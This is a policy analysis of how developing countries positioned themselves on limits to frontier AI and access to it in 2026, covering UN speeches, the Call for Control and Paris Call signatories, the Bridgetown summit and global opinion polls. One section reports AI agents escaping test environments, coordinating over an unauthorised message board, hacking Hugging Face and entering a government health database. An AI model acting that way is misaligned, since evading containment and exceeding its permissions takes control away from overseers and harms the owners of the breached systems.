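The table shows whether nine developing countries and Barbados, a high-income small island state, asked for limits on building frontier AI and whether they asked for wider access to AI. It relies mainly on speeches quoted in *What Non-Western Governments Said About AI at the UN* (Jahangir and Hendrix, 2026). Xinhua's *Roundup* (2026) adds Brazil, Geo News' *Pakistan urges human control over AI, warns against technological exclusion* (2026) adds detail on Pakistan, and Dunya News' *Developing nations demand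 greater say in AI governance* (2026) carries a Reuters report on the Democratic Republic of Congo. "None reported" means that these accounts contain no such request, though the full speeches may go further.

| Country and speaker | Limits on building frontier AI? | Wider access? |
|---|---|---|
| Pakistan, Foreign Minister Ishaq Dar | Yes, if the limits do not shut others out | Yes, equitable access |
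| Brazil, President Luiz Inácio Lula da Silva | Wants AI and big technology companies regulated; no limit specified | None reported |
| Türkiye, President Recep Tayyip Erdoğan | Wants a UN convention on AI; no limit specified | None reported |
| Barbados, Prime Minister Mia Mottley | Wants rules that every state can help to shape; no limit specified | None reported |
| South Africa, Foreign Minister Ronald Lamola | Wants an African role in the rules; no limit specified | Yes, more technological development in Africa |
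| DR Congo, Prime Minister Judith Suminwa Tuluka and Foreign Minister Thérèse Kayikwamba Wagner | Wants a part in writing standards; no limit specified | Yes, including a fund to build capacity |
| Bangladesh, Prime Minister Tarique Rahman | None reported | Yes, technology transfer, skills and affordable access |
| India, External Affairs Minister S. Jaishankar | None reported; claims each nation's right to its own models | Yes, partnerships with developing countries |
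| Nigeria, Vice President Kashim Shettima | Rejects "paranoia" about AI | Stresses the benefits for health, farming and schools |
| Argentina, President Javier Milei | No, opposes regulating in advance | None reported; offers companies tax incentives |

Of the ten states, only Pakistan clearly supported limits on frontier development, and only Argentina clearly opposed them. Five asked for wider access or more capacity. When states discussed rules, they most often asked for a part in making them, which leaves open whether the rules would be strict.

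### Pakistan's condition

According to Geo News, Dar told the Security Council that humans must keep control of how AI systems are structured and must limit the speed and nature of their future capabilities. He said Pakistan took seriously the calls to "pace" frontier AI, which means slowing development so that safety work can keep up, but added that "pacing must not become a new form of gatekeeping".

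If the leading companies agreed to slow down while their governments kept restricting exports of advanced chips, the companies would still have the best models. Developers in Pakistan would be unable to use the pause to catch up because they could not buy the chips. An agreement made for safety would then also protect the companies' lead. Dar warned that under such conditions a safety agenda could turn into technological exclusion.

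This combination of strict limits on building AI and loose limits on spreading it is what we would expect from a non-frontier state, given its interests. But Dar did not say how slow the pace should be or which capability should trigger a halt, so his speech supports the principle of a threshold but does not help decide where to set one.

His choice of forum could also defeat his purpose. The Express Tribune's *Pakistan warns against AI-driven inequality* (2026) reports that he wanted UN bodies with universal participation to handle all important questions about developing and deploying AI. At the same meeting, Russia's deputy ambassador asked for dialogue based on consensus. In a universal body that decided by consensus, the United States could veto any limit that Pakistan wanted.

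### Rules with no stated limit

Erdoğan said that "a common international legal framework for AI" was long overdue, but even a binding framework might require states only to share information. Lula accused a handful of companies of promoting "a race with no ethical boundaries" and of bypassing the UN and its scientific panel. Brazil might well support a limit on training, since he was objecting to how companies build AI. But his remedy, regulating big technology companies and AI, could mean anything from competition law to a ban.

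Mottley argued that a technology affecting every state needs "rules that every State has had the opportunity to shape". She has made more specific proposals on other occasions, such as giving buyers the right to shut a system off. According to Dunya News, Kayikwamba Wagner similarly told the Council that developing countries could not be reduced to "mere users of technologies designed elsewhere" and should not simply receive standards they had little part in writing.

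These are good arguments about consent, but they don't show how the governments would use a vote. A Congolese delegate with real influence might ask for a halt to dangerous training runs, or might drop that demand in exchange for a data centre.

The two African governments that mentioned minerals might have bargaining power that most non-frontier states lack. Suminwa linked AI infrastructure to cobalt and other critical minerals, and Lamola tied Africa's role in AI to its mineral resources and to processing more of them on the continent. Their remarks suggest they would bargain for industry and infrastructure. Neither is reported to have connected minerals with safety conditions on frontier companies.

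### Nigeria, Argentina and India

Shettima, reading a speech for President Bola Tinubu, said, "We refuse to surrender our technological future to paranoia." Jahangir and Hendrix read this as resistance to an approach that puts risk first. The statement is the clearest warning in the table that participation could loosen thresholds, because a government that thinks the danger is exaggerated has little reason to support protections against it.

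The sentence, however, concerns only Nigeria's own technological future, and Shettima acknowledged in the same speech that AI could be used "to wage war". A government can refuse to let fear keep AI out of its hospitals and still accept a ban on models that help people make biological weapons. In Seoul only two years earlier, Nigeria's minister had signed the plan to identify thresholds for severe risk. Nigerian policy may have hardened since then, or the two positions may always have been compatible.

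Milei objected to regulation itself. He said that state control of AI innovation would let a few people restrict what the rest may invent. He refused to regulate in advance and promised limited liability for companies that operate with AI agents. Under a consensus rule, Argentina could block a strict limit on training even if every frontier state wanted one. This hardly matters for now because, according to Xinhua, President Donald Trump told the same Assembly that the United States would reject any "globalist scheme" for controlling AI.

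India's position is harder to classify. Jaishankar defended "the right of each nation to shape its ecosystem", meaning its right to develop its own models and decide how to use them. This is stronger evidence that India would oppose a closed club of licensed developers than that it would oppose a capability ceiling that applies to everybody.

Bangladesh asked for technology transfer, training and affordable access, which poor countries have long requested in talks about other technologies. Rahman did not want the digital divide to become an AI divide, and Suminwa used almost the same image.

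The economic promises explain some of this emphasis. The World Bank has said that AI could give developing countries a century's worth of development within a decade if they fill gaps in electricity, connectivity and skills, according to Dunya News. The same report cites an IMF estimate that AI could raise sub-Saharan Africa's output by about 4 per cent over ten years. Leaders who believe the World Bank's forecast have reason to accept far more risk to get AI than those who believe the IMF's.

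### Where the requests for limits came from

The more explicit requests for limits in the Security Council came from rich countries and from the people building the technology. *安理会讨论人工智能发展与安全风险应对* (尚 and 谭, 2026), a Chinese-language Xinhua report, summarises several governments' speeches. Jean-Noël Barrot, the French foreign minister, said that the development of AI capabilities must keep in step with the human ability to understand, assess and control the risks. That is a principle for limiting development, and it came from a government whose officials had left thresholds out of the Paris summit statement 19 months earlier. The British foreign secretary said that AI's enormous benefits depended on regulation. Michael Kratsios, for the United States, replied that rapid progress was no reason to pause.

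French President Emmanuel Macron also called for more capacity. He told the Assembly that every region should have its own computing power, its own language models and the means to audit the systems it uses, and that France intended to take part in the race to develop frontier AI. South Korean President Lee Jae Myung focused on the risk that AI's benefits would be shared unevenly. Poor countries are therefore not the only ones asking for access, and a government that asks for it may still support limits.

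Sam Altman of OpenAI told the Council that companies should not build systems without strong evidence that they can align them, monitor them and keep them safe. Dario Amodei of Anthropic proposed narrow agreements that every country could support, such as a ban on using AI to develop biological weapons, along with ways for states to evaluate frontier models. Xinhua's *UN meeting calls for stronger governance, global cooperation on frontier AI* (2026) reports both speeches. Amodei's proposed ban suits a consensus rule well, since even the least willing government would find it hard to defend AI-designed pathogens. It would also require little change from Anthropic, which already tries to prevent that use.

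Most developing countries were vaguer about limits than Altman and Amodei were in their speeches, but almost none of the ten was laxer than the American government. Broader participation might therefore add few clear demands for thresholds, but also few governments more opposed to them than Washington already was.

### Red lines in Geneva

UN officials had raised the possibility of catastrophe before the Geneva meeting. Global Issues' *Global push for AI governance amid warnings of 'catastrophic harm'* (2026), a UN News article from the eve of the Dialogue, raised the question of whether AI could benefit everyone without causing catastrophic harm. According to IISD, a research institute that follows UN negotiations, Secretary-General António Guterres then named safety, red lines, capacity and transparency as four priorities in Geneva.

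The ambassadors of El Salvador and Estonia co-chaired the Dialogue and wrote its summary. They saw four areas of emerging agreement, as the UN Innovation Network's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance* sets out:

- AI holds great promise for development, provided that governments weigh its opportunities against its risks and build capacity as well as access.
- Gaps in computing power, data, skills and institutions still determine which countries can develop, govern and benefit from AI.
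- Developers and governments must consider human rights throughout an AI system's life, and especially the protection of children.
- No government, company or institution can govern AI alone.

None of the four areas of convergence is a red line or a threshold. Of Guterres's priorities, capacity is the most prominent in the list, and risk appears only as something to weigh against opportunity. This is roughly what one would expect from a summary of agreement among 163 delegations, including the United States. A proposal that a hundred governments supported and three rejected would not count as an area of convergence, so one can't tell from the list how many wanted red lines.

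Some people at the Dialogue, including Finlay and Costa Rica's technology minister, wanted agreed thresholds. The civil society coalitions, one of them called the Global South Alliance, asked for the summary to include red lines prohibiting mass surveillance using biometric data, social scoring, manipulative design, AI that uses lethal force, and AI that enhances chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear threats. Only the last of these closely resembles the thresholds in companies' policies. The others would add to the list of harms, mostly with things that governments rather than frontier laboratories do to people.

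The co-chairs' summary also stresses moving beyond access towards the capacity to develop, shape and govern AI, according to CADE's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Co-Chairs’ Summary finally published*. Greater capacity to govern AI would help a country check whether a model is dangerous. But greater capacity to develop it would eventually give the country an industry to protect, and a state with its own large models has more to lose from a cap on training, so it could be less willing to sign an agreement that imposes one.

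### The Group of 77

The Group of 77, the main bloc of developing countries at the UN, often issues joint statements with China. EJIL: Talk! found that the group's statement in Geneva does not mention human rights, dignity or freedom. The statement of a second group, which promotes cooperation on AI capacity, does not mention them either. By contrast, the EU, Australia and Uruguay called for AI grounded in international human rights law.

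Because the text leaves out human rights, the bloc's members would be unlikely to add surveillance or repression to the harms a threshold covers if they negotiated from it, whatever civil society groups in their countries wanted. But rich and poor countries did not divide neatly on this, since Japan's statement also left out human rights.

The scholars found little in the Geneva statements about a forum that could stop AI development from becoming a danger to peace and security. The recurring theme was universal access to AI together with the ability to govern it, which they thought most likely to produce real commitments. A bloc position is a compromise among members as different as Argentina's neighbours, small islands and large emerging economies, and it tends to contain what all of them can accept. Every member wants access, so it makes sense that a shared text would start there.

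### Whether the incidents of 2026 changed opinion

As the General Assembly opened in September, the UN's scientific panel on AI described how a swarm of OpenAI's agents had escaped their test environments in July, coordinated through an unauthorised message board and hacked Hugging Face, a platform where developers share models. On the day of the Council meeting, Australia's prime minister disclosed that an OpenAI agent had got into a government database of health statistics. Clément Delangue, who runs Hugging Face, briefed the Council alongside Altman.

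The Council had also discussed AI a year earlier, on September 24, 2025. Speakers at that meeting said that the misuse of AI, especially by armed forces, could threaten humanity's existence, according to the United Nations' *‘Innovation Must Serve Humanity — Not Undermine It’, Cautions Secretary-General*. CADE's *UN Security Council holds high-level debate on artificial intelligence* lists the members' main concerns as military misuse, digital inequality and the need for global rules. Members disagreed about whether to govern AI centrally or leave it to national authorities. Catastrophe was on the agenda before the incidents, but mostly as something armies might cause, whereas by September 2026 the danger under discussion was a company's own system acting against instructions.

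Pakistan's speeches changed in the same direction. In 2025 its defence minister wanted to prohibit applications "without meaningful human control" and warned against AI becoming a tool of coercion or a technological monopoly, according to The Express Tribune's *Pakistan pushes for UN oversight of AI* (2025). That speech was mainly about military AI. A year later, Dar spoke of limiting the speed and nature of AI's capabilities in general. But in November 2026 Pakistan's envoy again spoke to the Council about an arms race and keeping nuclear decisions in human hands, as Geo News' *At UNSC, Pakistan seeks AI guardrails to curb arms race* (2026) reports. Pakistan's interest in human control did not begin with Hugging Face, since it borders a nuclear-armed rival.

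India's speeches show less sign of growing alarm. Sibi George, a senior Indian diplomat, told the Security Council in 2025 that AI standards should address risks, build trust, promote innovation and make the benefits accessible to all (George, 2025, *UNSC Open Debate on ‘Artificial Intelligence and International Peace and Security’*). Jaishankar's best-known lines from 2026 are about national models. The difference could be because George was addressing the Security Council and Jaishankar the General Assembly.

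The incidents probably drew attention to frontier AI. Dunya News connects them with growing concern among leaders from Africa, Asia and Latin America. But France had chosen the Council's topic, which gave Dar an opening to speak about pacing that the 2025 debate had not. Nigeria's remark about paranoia also came after the incidents. If the incidents persuaded many developing countries to seek stricter limits, few of those countries said so in the speeches that reporters quoted.

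### How much speeches are worth

A speech commits a government to very little. Erdoğan can call for a convention without risking Turkish money, and Shettima can reject paranoia without vetoing anything. Leaders are also speaking to voters at home and to possible investors. Signatures on a specific text are somewhat better evidence of a government's position, and Finland and Norway launched such a text that same week, a September 21 call for control of frontier models.

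Reporters' choices distort the picture further. Most of the positions in the table come from the General Assembly debate, in which 128 delegations mentioned AI, and journalists were more likely to quote a striking word like "paranoia" than a paragraph on testing standards. A president who covers war, debt and climate in a single speech will also rarely have room to discuss the capability level at which a company should halt training.

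A government that did not mention thresholds does not necessarily oppose them. Bangladesh has no frontier company to restrain and needs skills and equipment, so it made sense for Rahman to devote a few sentences to what his government could hope to receive. Bangladesh might immediately sign a treaty that required only American and Chinese companies to stop at a dangerous level. But the speeches suggest that, if these governments had to choose, they would pursue better access before a stricter threshold.

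Frontier states may also settle some questions without developing states. The Center on International Cooperation describes a narrow deal between the United States and China on AI incidents, alongside coalitions of like-minded states and the UN's slower process.

### Three tests in 2027

The second Global Dialogue will meet in New York on May 3 and 4, 2027. Its co-chairs are the UN ambassadors of South Korea and of Saint Kitts and Nevis, one of the smallest states in the world. The scientific panel's next annual report will inform the discussion. The first Dialogue's summary listed no red lines among its areas of agreement, so any mention of them in the second summary's list would be a real change.

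Switzerland will host an AI summit in Geneva on June 21 and 22 under the theme "Bridging Innovation and Trust", according to Jahangir and Hendrix. The organisers could return to the plan made in Seoul to identify thresholds, which is still unfinished. Developing countries that signed the plan, including India and Nigeria, would then have to decide whether they still support it.

Britain will hold the presidency of the G20, and Prime Minister Andy Burnham wants to use it to seek a single set of global principles and standards for AI. Argentina, Brazil, India, South Africa and Türkiye are members, as are the United States and China. The G20 works by consensus, so Burnham may be tempted to offer a text that no member would reject. A draft with a specific threshold would be riskier but would show far more about where each government stands, because each would have to accept it, ask for something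 in return or reject it.

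## Which developing states signed calls for control of frontier AI

A signature is better evidence than a speech because the leader endorses wording that somebody else wrote, but only slightly better when the text isn't binding. President William Ruto of Kenya signed a call for mandatory testing of frontier models. It would be hard for him to claim later that Kenya opposes such testing, but he hasn't promised to pay for it or to give up anything in return.

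A signature on an open call is also stronger evidence of support than an endorsement at a summit. A government that attends a summit and refuses to sign the final text attracts attention, as the United States and Britain did in Paris in 2025. Hardly anyone notices when a leader doesn't sign an open call, so those who do sign probably mean it, and we can infer little from a missing name.

### The Call for Control

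Prime Minister Jonas Gahr Støre of Norway and President Alexander Stubb of Finland launched *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (President of the Republic of Finland, 2026) on September 21, two days before the Security Council met on AI. It refers to recent cases of AI systems getting round test safeguards and breaking into real systems, and makes three demands:

1. Companies should develop transparent safety protocols, including mandatory testing before release and evaluation by independent experts with enough access to judge the risks.
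2. Governments and regional organisations should coordinate standards, share reports of serious incidents, and make sure that countries in every region have access to scientific capacity, expertise and trusted evaluation.
3. UN members should explore creating an international institution that could set standards, enable verification, and "convene states when capability thresholds are crossed".

The third demand revives an idea that had disappeared from the summit texts after Seoul. It leaves open most of how strict the threshold would be, because the leaders named no capability level and the only stated consequence of crossing one is a meeting. If the institution had existed on September 1, when OpenAI concluded that its Astra model had reached the Critical level for cyberattack, governments would have met, but OpenAI could still have released the model with stronger safeguards. A meeting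 would still be of some use to a government like Kenya's, which might otherwise learn about such a model from the news.

The demands would do more to tighten the checks on developers. But the leaders listed "mandatory" testing among the things companies should do, without saying who would compel them.

The signatories also wanted to act "without widening the gap between countries in access to the benefits of AI". They asked for no limits on open-weight models or chips. That combination should suit developing countries. However, the second demand offers them expertise and evaluation, so a government that mainly wants computing power would get little from it.

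At launch, the call had 22 signatories from 20 countries and the European Commission, according to *Presidentti Stubb ja Norjan pääministeri* (President of the Republic of Finland, 2026). Five of the countries were developing: Kazakhstan, Kenya, Moldova, South Africa and Türkiye. Foreign minister Hakan Fidan signed for Türkiye, and presidents signed for the other four. The remaining 15 countries were rich and included Bahrain, Singapore and the United Arab Emirates as well as Western states.

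A Dutch version published the next day listed 21 countries. Stanciuc (2026) noted in *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call* that the United States, China, Britain, France, Japan and India had not signed. Brazil, Indonesia and Nigeria were not on the launch list either.

Thirty-two states had signed by November 20, according to Global Issues' *Bridgetown AI summit to tackle safety as risks outpace capacity to respond* (2026), a UN News article that does not name them. India, Brazil, Indonesia or Nigeria could therefore be among the twelve that joined after the launch. The United States and China almost certainly are not, since either signature would have been major news.

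### The Paris Call

On November 9 President Emmanuel Macron brought together about 50 leaders, company executives and researchers, some of them by video. The meeting led to the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security, which both governments and companies signed.

In the *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (Government of the Netherlands, 2026), the signatories agreed to work on a common framework for evaluating frontier models. It would focus on cyberattacks, on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and on loss of control. They also agreed to publish evaluation findings in a standard format, leaving out anything sensitive. Developers promised to disclose their models' capabilities and known risks, and to build mechanisms for shutting models down, even during training. Governments promised safe channels for whistleblowers. They also recognised that the law should make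 clear who is responsible for large-scale damage, including cross-border damage.

CeSIA, a French AI safety group, criticised the Paris Call as weak, and Stanciuc (2026), in *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call*, pointed out that it sets no shared limits on risk. The criticism is fair, because a developer can promise to build an off switch without committing to use it at any particular level of danger. Developers also agreed to support outside evaluation only "as appropriate and consistent with existing practices and arrangements", which may require little change from a company that already invites outside testers.

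The shutdown promise is still useful because it covers models that a company is training or using internally, whereas many safety rules apply only when a company releases a model. A government that later wanted to require a halt at some threshold would need companies to have a working off switch.

The signatories acknowledged the danger of people removing safeguards from open-weight models, but they wanted to preserve the benefits of open models for research and innovation. As with the Call for Control, a developing country could sign without accepting a new restriction on its own access.

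The Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026) lists six first signatories, none of them a developing country: Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, the Netherlands and Norway. The Dutch list, published a day later, adds Britain, Japan and Sierra Leone. Macron said on November 23 that 18 heads of state or government had signed.

The two calls had different weaknesses. The Call for Control mentioned thresholds, but no companies backed it. The Paris Call has no thresholds, and although OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft signed it, Google and Meta did not. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent took part in the Paris discussion, but neither the United States nor China signed.

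### The Bridgetown summit

Barbados and the UN held a special summit on AI safety in Bridgetown on November 23. Barbados is a high-income country, but Prime Minister Mia Mottley spoke there for small states, which she said often have no say in the rules that affect them. More than 250 representatives of governments, companies, universities and civil society took part, according to the Chinese-language Xinhua report *古特雷斯呼吁建立人工智能风险管理多边框架* (谭, 2026).

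The summit's Bridgetown Call to Action on AI Safety for Humanity is weaker evidence of any particular government's position than a signed declaration, because the organisers had planned no negotiated text. Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026) reports that the call urges governments, companies, financial institutions and foundations to invest more in AI capacity in the Global South. Participants also wanted stronger institutions to manage AI risks.

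Mottley said that participants had urged support for an international initiative to keep frontier models under human control. She presumably meant the Call for Control. Finland's minister Lulu Ranne said that the summit had heeded that call, according to Telecompaper's *UN Special Summit on AI Safety*.

Participants proposed that countries in each region share a pool of graphics processing units, the chips that run most AI. Governments, businesses and philanthropies would work together on these pools, so that no country went without access to at least a modest amount of computing power. A university could use that access to check whether a model is safe in a local language or to adapt a small model for clinics, but not to train a frontier model. Regional pools would therefore be compatible with a strict cap on the largest training runs, but not with a chip export rule with a low threshold.

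#### A framework within a year

Secretary-General António Guterres asked UN members to begin talks on a multilateral AI risk management framework. allAfrica's *UN Chief Urges Talks On Global Ai Safety Framework* (2026), another UN News article, lists elements he wanted, including common approaches to testing, basic transparency, independent evaluation of advanced models, and support so that every country could apply the rules. According to Xinhua, he wanted governments to develop it within a year. Guterres leaves office at the end of December, so his successor will have to hold governments to that.

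He also said that AI models "cannot go faster than the capacity to control their safety". Taken literally, that would strictly limit development, but the framework would be much milder. Amandeep Singh Gill, the UN's envoy for digital technologies, described it as something countries could use to build their own safety institutions, not as a treaty or regulation.

Many countries do need such institutions. Gill cited a World Bank report that counts 500 incident response teams in high-income countries and six in low-income ones. A country without a team might not notice that an AI agent had broken into its tax office's computers. An international threshold would be of limited use to a government that could neither check whether a model had crossed it nor respond to the consequences, which is a good reason to treat capacity as part of safety. But a framework could give every country a response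 team without restricting what frontier companies build.

#### Mottley's shut-off right

According to allAfrica, Mottley agreed that a frontier AI company should pay for the damage if its agent broke into a Barbadian bank, and that her government needed an emergency "kill switch" for the company's models. She argued that the ability to stop using a product must be "a condition of the sale".

Liability would cover a danger that a shut-off right doesn't, such as an agent that attacks the bank from a server in California. It would at least give the company a financial reason to test the agent more carefully before using it. Barbados would probably need foreign courts to enforce a judgment against an American company. The Paris Call's sentence on cross-border damage could matter here if governments turned it into law.

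A country of fewer than 300,000 people also has little power to dictate terms of sale, because a company could decline to sell there. If dozens of small states insisted on the same clause, the company might find it cheaper to build the switch into every contract than to lose them all.

### How many of the signatories were developing countries

About 130 of the UN's 193 members are developing countries by the World Bank's income groups, but developing countries made up a much smaller share of the signatories of the two calls. The published lists used here don't name every signatory, so the table gives ranges that cover every possible mix of rich and developing countries among the unnamed ones. The ranges assume that nobody withdrew.

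| Text and date | States | Developing countries | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Call for Control, September 21 | 20 | 5 | 25% |
| Call for Control, November 20 | 32 | 5 to 17 | 16% to 53% |
| Paris Call, first six signatories | 6 | 0 | 0% |
| Paris Call, Dutch list of November 10 | 9 | 1 | 11% |
| Paris Call, November 23 | 18 | 1 to 10 | 6% to 56% |
| UN membership | 193 | about 130 | 67% |

When the Call for Control launched, almost a quarter of the UN's rich members signed it, compared with about 4 per cent of its developing members. Even if every later signatory was a developing country, developing countries would still make up a smaller share of the signatories than of the UN's membership.

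The AI summit texts drew a larger share of their support from developing countries. These countries made up a third of the states that backed the Seoul ministers' plan to identify thresholds. They also made up 45 per cent of the states that the Indian embassy listed as endorsing the New Delhi text, which does not mention risk.

On these numbers, the most active supporters of limits are rich states that do not build frontier AI. Finland and Norway led the first call, and France led the second. This fits the argument that states want stricter limits when they face AI's risks without sharing its profits, but suggests the argument applies better to Norway than to Malawi. Malawi does not necessarily oppose limits, since its government may never have considered the text.

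### Who was asked

Støre and Stubb launched their call with a group of leaders already supporting it. Such groups usually form through diplomats and personal contacts, and this one appears to have done so too. Eleven of the 20 countries on the launch list were European, and six were Nordic or Baltic. None was in Latin America, the Caribbean or South Asia. Sweden was also missing, but its absence doesn't imply that it wants laxer rules than Denmark.

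Disagreement does not easily explain several of the absences. Costa Rica was not on the list, although its technology minister had argued for agreed thresholds in July. Pakistan was also missing, although its foreign minister supported limits on frontier AI at the Security Council two days after the launch. Mottley did not sign at launch either, but she hosted a summit on AI safety two months later.

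Many other governments were new to the subject. Guterres said that 111 of the countries at July's Global Dialogue had never taken part in a discussion on AI. When Norwegian and Finnish diplomats made calls about frontier models in September, they were unlikely to have contacted those countries' leaders first.

Suppose half of all governments want mandatory testing. Only 30 per cent of these supporters sign, because the organisers don't reach them all, and 5 per cent of the other governments sign out of courtesy. A signature then raises the chance that a government wants mandatory testing from 50 to 86 per cent, while not signing lowers it only to 42 per cent. The percentages are invented, but a signature will be much more informative than an absence as long as most supporters fail to sign.

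We can infer more from a state's absence as time passes, because both calls remain open to new signatories. If Indonesia still hasn't signed the Call for Control by the middle of 2027, after diplomats have promoted it at several UN meetings, not having been invited will be a weak explanation.

### What the developing signatories have in common

Of the five developing countries that signed the Call for Control at launch, four are upper-middle-income and one, Kenya, is lower-middle-income. This could support the theory that people accept less risk as they grow richer, but it could equally be because richer governments have more diplomats to read and clear a foreign text. Poverty does not rule out support, since Sierra Leone, one of the world's poorest countries, signed the Paris Call.

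The developing countries that signed were also medium-sized or small. India, Indonesia, Pakistan, Nigeria, Brazil and Bangladesh, the most populous developing countries apart from China, did not sign at launch. Large countries have more hope of building powerful AI themselves and may be warier of rules that could stop them. But the United Arab Emirates signed even though it trains its own large models, so this ambition doesn't always stop a government from signing.

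Most of the five already had close links with the sponsors or with earlier work on AI safety. Moldova is a candidate for EU membership, Türkiye belongs to NATO with Norway and Finland, and Kenya was a founding member of the international network of government AI safety institutes. But the group was not simply a Western bloc, since South Africa belongs to BRICS with China and Russia, and Kazakhstan has close ties with both countries.

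An earlier commitment to thresholds did not reliably predict which developing countries would sign the Call for Control. Of the nine whose ministers backed the Seoul plan in 2024, only Kenya and Türkiye were on the Call's launch list. India, Indonesia, Mexico, Nigeria, the Philippines, Rwanda and Ukraine were not. South Africa, Kazakhstan and Moldova signed the Call although they had not backed the Seoul plan.

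This turnover suggests that more developing countries are willing to support thresholds in principle than any one list shows. Twelve developing countries endorsed the Seoul plan, the Call for Control at its launch, or both, and Sierra Leone's signature in Paris brings the number open to some international control of frontier AI to 13. That is only a tenth of the developing countries in the UN, and none of the 13 had to give anything up in exchange for the limits it endorsed.

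## Public opinion, and whether talk of extinction distracts from present harms

At least in democracies, leaders have to consider their voters when deciding whether to sign calls for control of frontier AI. Surveys mostly find that people in poorer countries worry less about AI than people in richer ones, so voters in poorer countries probably put little pressure on their governments to demand strict thresholds. But pollsters rarely ask about catastrophe or what companies should be allowed to build, and the wording of a question can reverse the answer.

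### How worried people are, by region

Pew Research Center, an American polling organisation, surveyed more than 50,000 people in 37 countries between February and June 2026 (The News International, *Do people trust China more than the US on AI?*, 2026). More of them expected AI to destroy jobs than to create them. Concern was especially widespread in high-income countries (Lippert, *Globally, More People Expect AI to Cause Job Loss Than Growth*, 2026), where people were also more likely to expect job losses than those in middle-income countries (Southern, *More People Expect AI To Cut Jobs Than Add Them, Pew Finds*, 2026). Pew compares only these two income groups, so its results may not apply to the poorest countries, such as Malawi.

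Gallup, another American pollster, published its own survey of 37 countries the same month. In 34 of them, more adults felt positive about AI than negative (Chalfant, 2026, *Adults worldwide feel more positive on AI, poll finds*). *AI Optimism Globally Widespread Despite Uneven Use* (Diego-Rosell, 2026) found high levels of worry in Western countries. The polling company Ipsos found a similar divide in its 2026 survey of 32 countries, with people in Asia and Latin America more excited and people in Europe and North America more nervous.

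Latin America doesn't always fit this pattern. In Pew's 2025 survey of 25 countries, Brazil was one of the five most worried, along with the United States, Italy, Australia and Greece. For the 2019 World Risk Poll, Gallup asked about 150,000 people in 142 countries whether machines that can think and make decisions would mostly help or mostly harm people over the next 20 years. About half of Latin Americans expected mostly harm, a slightly larger share than in North America and several times the share in East Asia. The poll was taken three years before ChatGPT was released, so people were responding more to the idea of such machines than to an actual product.

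Trust in regulators also varies. Pew Research Center's *How People Around the World View AI* (2025) found that more people trusted their own country and the EU to regulate AI than trusted the United States or China. But in the 2026 survey, according to The News International, people in Bangladesh, Malaysia, Pakistan, Sri Lanka, the West Bank and East Jerusalem trusted China more. Thresholds written by the United States might therefore be hard to defend in Bangladesh or Pakistan, however strict they were.

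### Why hopeful people can still want strict limits

The Pew and Gallup results seem to contradict each other. IT-Online, a South African news site, gives the medians from Pew's 2025 survey: 34 per cent of adults were more concerned than excited about the growing use of AI in daily life, 16 per cent were more excited than concerned, and 42 per cent were equally both. Those who were more excited than concerned were not the largest group in any of the 25 countries. But a year later Gallup found more positive than negative feelings almost everywhere.

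The two pollsters chose different countries, and opinion may have changed, but the questions probably explain much of the gap. If 100 people gave exactly Pew's median answers, and a question without a middle option then led 31 of the 42 undecided people to answer positively and 11 negatively, positive answers would lead by 47 to 45 without anyone having changed their mind.

When Gallup tested draft survey questions on 48 people in Colombia, India, South Africa and Britain, it found that people can be both hopeful and worried about AI. In *How Gallup Developed Global Survey Questions About AI*, Lau and Nugroho describe an Indian participant who was "70% hopeful and 30% worried". A South African was proud of ChatGPT, which he called his company's fifteenth employee, but also said, "This thing is gonna kill us". Gallup dropped the question that made people choose between hope and worry, and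 now asks separate yes-or-no questions about each.

The South African's position is less contradictory than it sounds. In the model used earlier for states, someone who gains 2 from each unit of AI capability and has a vulnerability of 2 prefers a limit of 1. If companies build AI up to 1.5, this person gains 3 and loses 2.25. They are better off than they would be without AI, and might well tell a pollster that they feel positive about it. But they would still prefer a limit of 1, which would raise their net gain from 0.75 to 1.

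The University of Melbourne and the accounting firm KPMG surveyed more than 48,000 people in 47 countries around the start of 2025. About three in five people in emerging economies trusted AI, compared with two in five in advanced ones. Across all the countries, 70 per cent thought AI needed regulation. That result is only weak support for strict catastrophic thresholds, because "regulation" could mean anything from labels on fake videos to a halt in training.

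People also answer these questions with a particular product in mind. Lau and Nugroho found that participants generally took AI to mean chatbots, and that some South Africans called all AI "ChatGPT". Someone who says AI makes them happy is therefore probably talking about a tool they would like to keep. That opinion is relevant to limits on spreading AI, but hardly to how capable the next model should be.

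In a survey paid for by Google, which sells AI, Ipsos (2026) asked people in 21 countries to choose between advancing AI and protecting the industries it affects. Respondents preferred advancing AI, but someone could hold that view and still support a ban on models that help make biological weapons.

None of these questions is about anything close to a catastrophic threshold. A better question would be whether a company should have to stop training a model if tests showed it could help someone start an epidemic, and whether the answer would change if stopping delayed cheaper medical care. The second part matters most in poor countries because it measures what people would give up.

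### Whose opinions the polls miss

Online surveys in poorer countries reach an unrepresentative part of the population. Ipsos warns that its online samples in countries such as Indonesia, Mexico and South Africa are more urban, educated or affluent than the population as a whole. In 20 of the 21 countries in the Google survey, more than half of respondents had used an AI application in the past year. Usage that high is more plausible among people who answer online surveys than among the whole population.

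Suppose that 40 per cent of a country's adults are online and that 70 per cent of those adults are excited about AI, compared with 40 per cent of adults who are offline. An online poll would put excitement at 70 per cent, but the true figure for all adults is 52 per cent. An online poll could also understate excitement, since office workers in a capital city may have more reason to fear for their jobs than farmers do.

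Face-to-face interviews reach many people whom online panels miss. Pew Research Center used them, with national samples, for the spring 2026 survey results described in its *Methodology*. Pew also found less concern outside the rich countries, so online sampling probably doesn't explain the whole difference.

No method can record the views of people who have no opinion about AI, though a catastrophe would harm them too. In Pew's 2025 survey, a median of 14 per cent had heard nothing at all about AI, and Gallup's interviewers can skip the questions on attitudes for such people.

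### The claim that extinction talk takes attention and money

Many people who want strict rules for AI think that warnings about extinction distract from the harm AI already does. A 2023 editorial in *Nature* took this view, urging people to stop talking about "tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today". *Big bang, low bar*, a 2024 paper, quotes the editorial and disputes it.

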